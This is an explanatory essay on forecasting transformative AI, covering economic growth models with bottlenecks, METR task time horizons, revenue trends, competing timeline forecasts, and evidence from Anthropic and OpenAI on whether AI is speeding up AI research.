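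Suppose making a product requires ten tasks, with 100 workers divided equally among them. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, but nobody can speed up the tenth, perhaps because customers want a person to do it or the law requires one. The 90 freed workers move to that task, which now has 100 workers instead of 10. If the product needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise only tenfold, however good the machines become. If the machines instead make workers ten times faster at the nine tasks, output rises a little over fivefold.

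In practice, people can often use more of what has become cheap in place of what is still expensive. Economists measure how easily with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions. If f is the share of tasks that nobody can speed up, and the other tasks become free, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula simplifies to a rise in output by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

for any σ below 1. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

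| Share of tasks that nobody can speed up | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider a σ of one third pessimistic. But those estimates come from modest changes in a working economy, and may not apply to one in which 90 per cent of tasks cost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit they have no good evidence about f.

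Even so, the table shows that bottlenecks of this kind allow a very large increase in output. The dispute is about how long the increase takes. A hundredfold rise takes 17 or 18 years at 30 per cent a year. Over 40 years, a hundredfold rise requires growth of 12 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise requires about 6 per cent. The length of time also helps to explain why past automation changed the growth rate so little. By Roodman's figures, world output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, an average of 2.3 per cent a year.

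Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible path from AI's first large economic effects to full automation takes about 30 to 40 years. They add that steady automation would not produce steady growth, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks and so brings by far the biggest gains. That final burst of growth would not happen if the law permanently reserved a tenth of those tasks for people.

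### Estimates that differ a hundredfold

According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect in that time by the average cost saving. With made-up numbers, for example, if AI affects 5 per cent of work and saves 30 per cent of its cost, the gain is 1.5 per cent. If it affects 40 per cent and saves 60 per cent, the gain is 24 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year, which would roughly double American growth. The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, so the answer depends almost entirely on the two inputs. Acemoglu chose his inputs in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

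*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists published estimates of growth from AI, including 0.25 to 0.6 per cent from economists at the OECD, 0.29 per cent from economists at the European Central Bank, and 30 per cent from Epoch AI. The last comes from its model *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment pays for chips and research, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. A hypothetical planner chooses the level of investment that is best for consumers in the long run. During automation, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent rate of 3 per cent a year.

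Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how little automation this took. With the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Under the bottleneck formula, with the model's standard σ of about 0.6, making 30 per cent of tasks free multiplies output by about 2.5. That gives growth of 20 per cent a year if it happens over five years, but less than 4 per cent if it takes 25. So the high growth comes largely from the assumption that automation is quick.

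The standard settings also give 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They added three kinds of friction: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much work AI can take over, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth was then 12 per cent with 40 per cent of tasks automated, and still passed 30 per cent near full automation.

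GATE's investment figures are a bigger problem. The model put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced, was $500 billion. The first two frictions reduced the model's figure only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, or that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because Epoch AI's technical paper on *GATE* (2025) lists several omissions that would slow automation, such as data shortages and the ways physical work differs from other work. The model also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, which would raise growth. Because its fast growth depends on a level of investment that nobody is making, the model is better evidence that bottlenecks need not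 stop a growth explosion than that one is coming soon.

### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth were close, some economic statistics should already be changing. For example, if machines were starting to replace workers on a large scale, the share of income going to the owners of capital should be rising. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, designed seven tests for such changes using American data on productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five pointed away from an explosion, and the other two pointed towards one so slowly that extending their trends would put it around 2100. Data for the information technology sector alone were slightly more favourable to an explosion, though still not within the next few decades.

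Nordhaus's data end around 2014, before current AI systems existed. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 because of the tests, but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100. He expects the signs to appear in one sector before the whole economy, and AI is now the obvious candidate.

A sharp acceleration in growth could come with only a short warning. Christiano estimates that an automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about five percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and ten points a year or two later. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled every year from its level in July 2026, it would reach a tenth of the American economy in about five years, and growth would look fairly normal for most of that time. Davidson notes that many small, fast-growing sectors have levelled off, and growth would also look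 normal if AI revenue did so next year.

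## Trends in AI capability, computing power and revenue

Most people who expect advanced AI soon do not get their dates from the long history of growth. They extend a trend in AI itself. A forecaster who does this picks a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the computing power that goes into the largest model or the revenue of AI companies. She then decides what value it will have when AI is transformative, and extends the trend until it gets there. If the quantity doubles every D months, the wait in months is

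D × log₂(target ÷ present value)

Forecasters can usually agree on the present value and, roughly, on the doubling time D, but agreeing on the target is much harder. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, and one forecaster thinks transformative AI needs 100 times the present value while another thinks it needs 100,000 times. Their dates will be about five years apart even if they agree on every data point.

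More data on the trend won't settle what level it must reach, because nobody has a scale for AI capability itself. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or an enormous one. A forecaster therefore needs a separate argument to connect the measured quantity to what AI can do in the world.

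### Using the brain to set the target

In a long draft report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time. She made six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The smallest was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a middling estimate of the brain's speed. The largest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. For three others, she estimated how much training an artificial network as large as a brain would need, and she based the last on the size of the human genome.

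Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65 per cent of the weight, the evolution anchor 10 per cent and the anchor based on brain development 5 per cent. She forecast the largest training run anybody could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The date for each anchor is the first year in which that run is large enough to meet it. Her overall median was about 2050.

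The two extreme anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. At one doubling a year, closing that gap would take more than half a century, so the forecast date depends largely on the weight given to each anchor. Cotra's later revisions also came partly from a change in the target. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she thought AI able to take over AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce the rest. When she, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the automation of remote jobs in late 2023, she put it about 13 years away, against roughly 4 years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil.

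By 2026 Cotra had moved to METR, which evaluates AI models, and was forecasting the length of tasks AI can do. In November she calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation.

### How long a task AI can do

Forecasters now use METR's time horizons more than any other trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR pays skilled people to do most of them as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at different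 task lengths. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours or do whatever a professional does in that time. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would be faster.

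In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period but only 131 days, a little over four months, from 2023 on.

By then the best models could do nearly all the tasks, which made the measurements much less certain. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found a statistical mistake in its method, and fixing it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

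In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours. Cotra had decided in March that her forecast of 24 hours was much too low, but it was nearly right, at least on this different set of tasks.

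### From 27 hours to a date

The table extends the trend from 27 hours in November 2026. It counts a working month as 167 hours, a working year as 2,000 hours and a career as 40 working years. The three doubling times are METR's latest figure, its January figure for the period since 2023, and its original figure from March 2025.

| Target length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
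|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | September 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year | October 2028 | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| A career | May 2030 | January 2031 | August 2033 |

At the latest pace, setting the target at tasks that take a career instead of a month delays the date by 32 months. The choice of doubling time changes the date little for the nearest target but by more than three years for the furthest. In April 2026 the best published horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, an eighth of Opus 4.6's horizon at 50 per cent. If the ratio is still about the same, a forecaster who requires 80 per cent success has to wait three more doublings, or about 11 months.

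Nobody knows which row is right. A job may not be equivalent to a very long task, so a company might replace its programmers with AI that can do a month of work at a time, or might still need them when AI can do a year's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should get faster, which would happen if going from a month to a year were easier than going from an hour to a day.

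### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that agents rarely have to manage scarce resources or deal with anyone else, and that their mistakes seldom have consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circle. METR concedes much of the first objection. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

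The November round included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

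OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough comparison in METR's units. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of the company's research tasks that agents finished unaided. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Curves through these points put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but the increase since March implies a doubling time of around five months, not much slower than METR's. At that rate, agents would need about a year and a half to reach 27 hours on OpenAI's tasks.

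The results are worse at 80 per cent success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's data with an estimated time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's tasks in September. That estimate is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes. When he compares similar models, the ratio is 33. He also finds that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Agents there apparently still fail fairly often even on short tasks, which matters much more if nobody checks their work.

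In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI models did more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of answers good enough to use unedited rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

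Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, while the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The two figures are compatible because success in this kind of work depends little on task length. Making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only six or seven points, so a ten-point gain in success rate translates into a very large increase in task length. This illustrates the problem Lewis describes. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will do most of these tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time, which they regard as an upper bound.

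### Erdil's case for 2045

In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made the best-known argument for later dates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025). His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or 2045, which was half the wait he gave in 2023. He gave it about a 30 per cent chance of happening within ten years. He is not sceptical about AI in general, and that same month he helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

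Erdil thinks revenue is the most reliable trend to extend, and that Nvidia's is the best to use because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to nearly everyone who runs AI. His target is the total wages paid for jobs that can be done from home. These come to about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, he estimates, about $20 trillion worldwide, allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

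He doubts that revenue will keep growing at its current rate. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's revenue had also been rising by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He therefore expects the growth rate to drop by about 30 per cent with each doubling.

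The slowdown has not shown up in AI companies' revenue. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $100 billion, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. Even if the industry's revenue was $30 billion a year in April 2025, it has since doubled about every nine months.

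AI revenue would have to double 7.6 times to grow from $100 billion to $20 trillion. If it doubles every nine months, it will get there in spring 2032. If Erdil's slowdown starts now, it will take about 25 years, until the early 2050s. The $20 trillion target may also be too high, because AI might do the work for much less than people charge. If AI work cost a tenth of the wage, revenue would only have to reach $2 trillion, which would happen in late 2029 at the current pace. Internet revenue kept doubling for ten years before it slowed, so the past year and a half of AI revenue is evidence against an early slowdown but tells us little about a later one.

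Erdil also thinks that people who expect short timelines are extrapolating from a feeling that AI is getting more impressive, since no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work. Results from METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI mostly support him on this point. Models that can complete well-defined coding tasks that would take a person a day still fail at ordinary assignments that would take a few hours.

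Erdil's next argument relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. The brain did not evolve to do arithmetic, so computers are billions of times faster at it. They are only about a thousand times faster at translation, and Erdil estimated that they are less than ten times faster at long research tasks that require many actions. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that involves images, long documents and many steps. He concludes that AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had the computing power of about four million human brains. In 20 years, if the world spends $10 trillion a year on chips, it could have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

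Agents have improved at long coding tasks faster than this argument suggests, and METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But Erdil was right that they would be expensive. OpenAI estimates that median daily spending on coding agents among its researchers rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. His requirement also seems too high, because it counts every brain on Earth and only some people do remote work. If a tenth of people do, the requirement falls tenfold, and the date moves about four and a half years earlier at the growth rate his figures imply.

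Finally, he thinks AI is unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software. He argues that research is messy work that should be about as hard to automate as other remote jobs. It also needs experiments, which need chips, and many software improvements only work at large scale. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. He admitted that these arguments were not very strong.

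He also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, contradicts this if correct. That is still far from a tenfold acceleration, and it may go no further if chips become the bottleneck. But with revenue also growing faster than he expected, a 30 per cent chance of full automation of remote work by 2035 now looks too low.

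### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project centres its forecasts on the feedback that Erdil doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the group's April 2025 scenario, in which coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. Much of the difference comes from assuming a smaller speed-up of research before that point. In August, Greenblatt (2025) had noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than before, but that the large jumps he had thought possible had not come. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than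 in the scenario and that he now expected "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. He added that his own dates had been later than 2027 even when the scenario came out.

The December model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and software progress full coding automation would take. By August 2026 the project preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. His target was an uplift of 20, so the excess would have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

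This target poses fewer problems than a time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. The date depends more on the present uplift. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029. That value is the top of the range METR found in an experiment whose result it thinks was too low. After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran until 2070.

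In November they moved much further, mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice the historical speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and the project used this to calculate a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much by November. The new evidence contradicted the assumption that had pushed their dates back in 2025.

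Their new milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
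| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the paths with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030.

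The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Two use METR's estimate directly, and two others use what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work. METR would not be surprised by any acceleration figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If an observation has less than a 4 per cent chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong, and outsiders cannot yet check the observation. The forecasters are not independent either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article about the METR report.

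Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, his commentary on the update, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

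## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue as before. Until recently, progress in AI came from people doing research with ever more computing power. If AI now does part of that research, past trends understate future progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI needs ten more years of progress at the 2024 pace. If the pace has permanently doubled, she should expect to wait five years. If it is double the 2024 pace this year, four times that pace next year and eight times the year after, she should expect to wait two and a half years. If the help from AI soon wears off, her estimate stays close to ten. Much of the disagreement between forecasters who expect slow progress and those who expect fast progress is about which of these cases applies.

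### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists have a simple model of research that forecasters apply to AI. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given ability, and let E be research effort. The yearly growth rate of S is

g = k × E^a ÷ S^b

where k is a constant. The power a sets how much extra effort helps, and it may be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The power b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

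While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does all of it, better software means more or cleverer AI researchers on the same chips. E then rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

g = k × S^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is larger than b and slows if it is smaller, because each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If a exceeds b by 0.3, the next two take 4.9 and 4.0 months, and the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 32 months. As with Roodman's curve for the world economy, the equation must stop applying before then, though software could improve enormously first. If a is 0.3 below b, the next two doublings take 7.4 and 9.1 months, and the tenth takes more than three years. So AI could do all AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion.

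Past progress gives a hint about the powers a and b. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year, which means S doubles about 2.6 times a year. If that pace has been steady, growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and a ÷ b equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort doubled once a year, the ratio is 2.6 and the loop would keep speeding up. If effort doubled three times a year, the ratio is about 0.9 and the loop would fade.

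The result therefore depends on what counts as effort. The number of researchers is very unlikely to have grown eightfold a year, so counting only people favours the explosion. But researchers also use computing power for experiments, and that has probably grown much faster than the number of researchers.

### Experiments need chips

People with slow timelines, including Erdil, emphasize that an AI company can run more AI researchers as its software improves, but cannot produce more chips that way. Suppose E combines labour L and experimental computing C as L^w × C^(1 − w). If the supply of chips is fixed and labour grows with S, progress accelerates only if a × w is larger than b. If labour has half the weight, a must be more than twice b. If research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without adding chips soon stops helping.

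Those who expect an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the saving is complete, the original condition applies again. It probably isn't, because the value of some ideas becomes clear only in very large training runs.

OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. The company calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

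### Two years of progress in one at Anthropic

Epoch AI points out that if AI is speeding up AI research, scores on capability tests should start to rise faster. METR used this kind of measurement to estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and saw internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

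The public part of the case centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

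Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more kinds of research speeds up progress further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

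A doubled pace does not show that a is larger than b. If AI multiplies each researcher's productivity by a fixed factor, progress speeds up at once and then drifts back towards its old rate as improvements get harder to find. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and is not confident.

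Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

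### What staff say, and how much code they write

Anthropic's employees give far higher numbers. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers almost no weight, because people answered quickly and a researcher who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small, badly worded staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a no.

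Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Its later data suggest a speed-up. However, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers now work faster with AI, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster.

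Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa estimated what this would mean for research output in a METR note (2026). Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the time they spent on other work, so both research and code could at most double. Since code rose eightfold, researchers must be able to use extra code in place of other work. On a standard assumption about how easily they can do so, their research output rose by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

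Kwa found a more than twofold gain in every version he tried, but not all of his colleagues at METR agree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. One commenter replied that it is now easier to test more ideas in code, but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gave much more detail than Anthropic had made public. The agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at a time. Median spending was $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over a working year.

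Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend tracking the share of research budgets that goes to capital rather than wages, partly because benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated.

TechRadar reports that between August and October the agents succeeded in an estimated 69 per cent of communication tasks but 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They could monitor a training run 79 per cent of the time, but wrote working software for running and serving models only 25 per cent of the time. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far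 below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The form of the question may explain much of the difference, since people probably think harder when they have to say what they would give up.

OpenAI's progress on its own version of Epoch AI's index has barely accelerated. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the best models since late 2024. In that period, agents went from a minor tool to doing several working days of labour per researcher. Each company calculates its own index, so OpenAI's points may not be comparable with Anthropic's, but the growth rates are still hard to reconcile with a general doubling of the pace of progress.

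Another of OpenAI's measurements shows a much larger change. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code it did not see in training. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

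The factor of seven is partly due to the slow start. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time through training after pretraining, so the measure missed most of the progress. The later speed-up may have come simply from the company going back to work on pretraining. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that. Even if the bend is real, the data do not show whether AI, larger training runs or new human ideas caused it.

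### Did Anthropic just catch up?

Capability scores have accelerated before without AI speeding up the research. Since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. The blogger nostalgebraist finds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 acceleration, because they were not good enough then. Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later from training reasoning models on a large scale.

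This would explain why OpenAI's index has hardly accelerated since August 2025, as OpenAI had already made its gain. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. If this explanation is right, a forecaster should treat the doubling as a one-time event.

But the speed-up seems to have grown during 2026, which a single step in late 2025 does not explain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report and 1.7 in a later document. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer unreleased models. He concedes that, with only the public models, one could still argue that the pace did not change apart from a jump when Anthropic released Mythos, a new and larger class of model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed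 by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. METR also had other evidence, which was redacted, that it found more informative than the graph.

The earlier acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, but the fourth, built from a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed none.

### Choosing the right experiment

Much of research consists of deciding what to try, which is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff gave a similar account in the company's own study. Staff working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas with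 Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

A test of research judgment also found that models did worse than people. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between the research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Other researchers agree with their choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Because the benchmark compares models with expert preferences rather than experimental results, a model could also score badly by being right when the experts are wrong.

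### The sceptics

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in August 2026 that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their claim is compatible with METR's finding, since METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting people. Someone who accepts both would expect progress to be faster than in 2024, but not to accelerate on its own until agents can also do open-ended research.

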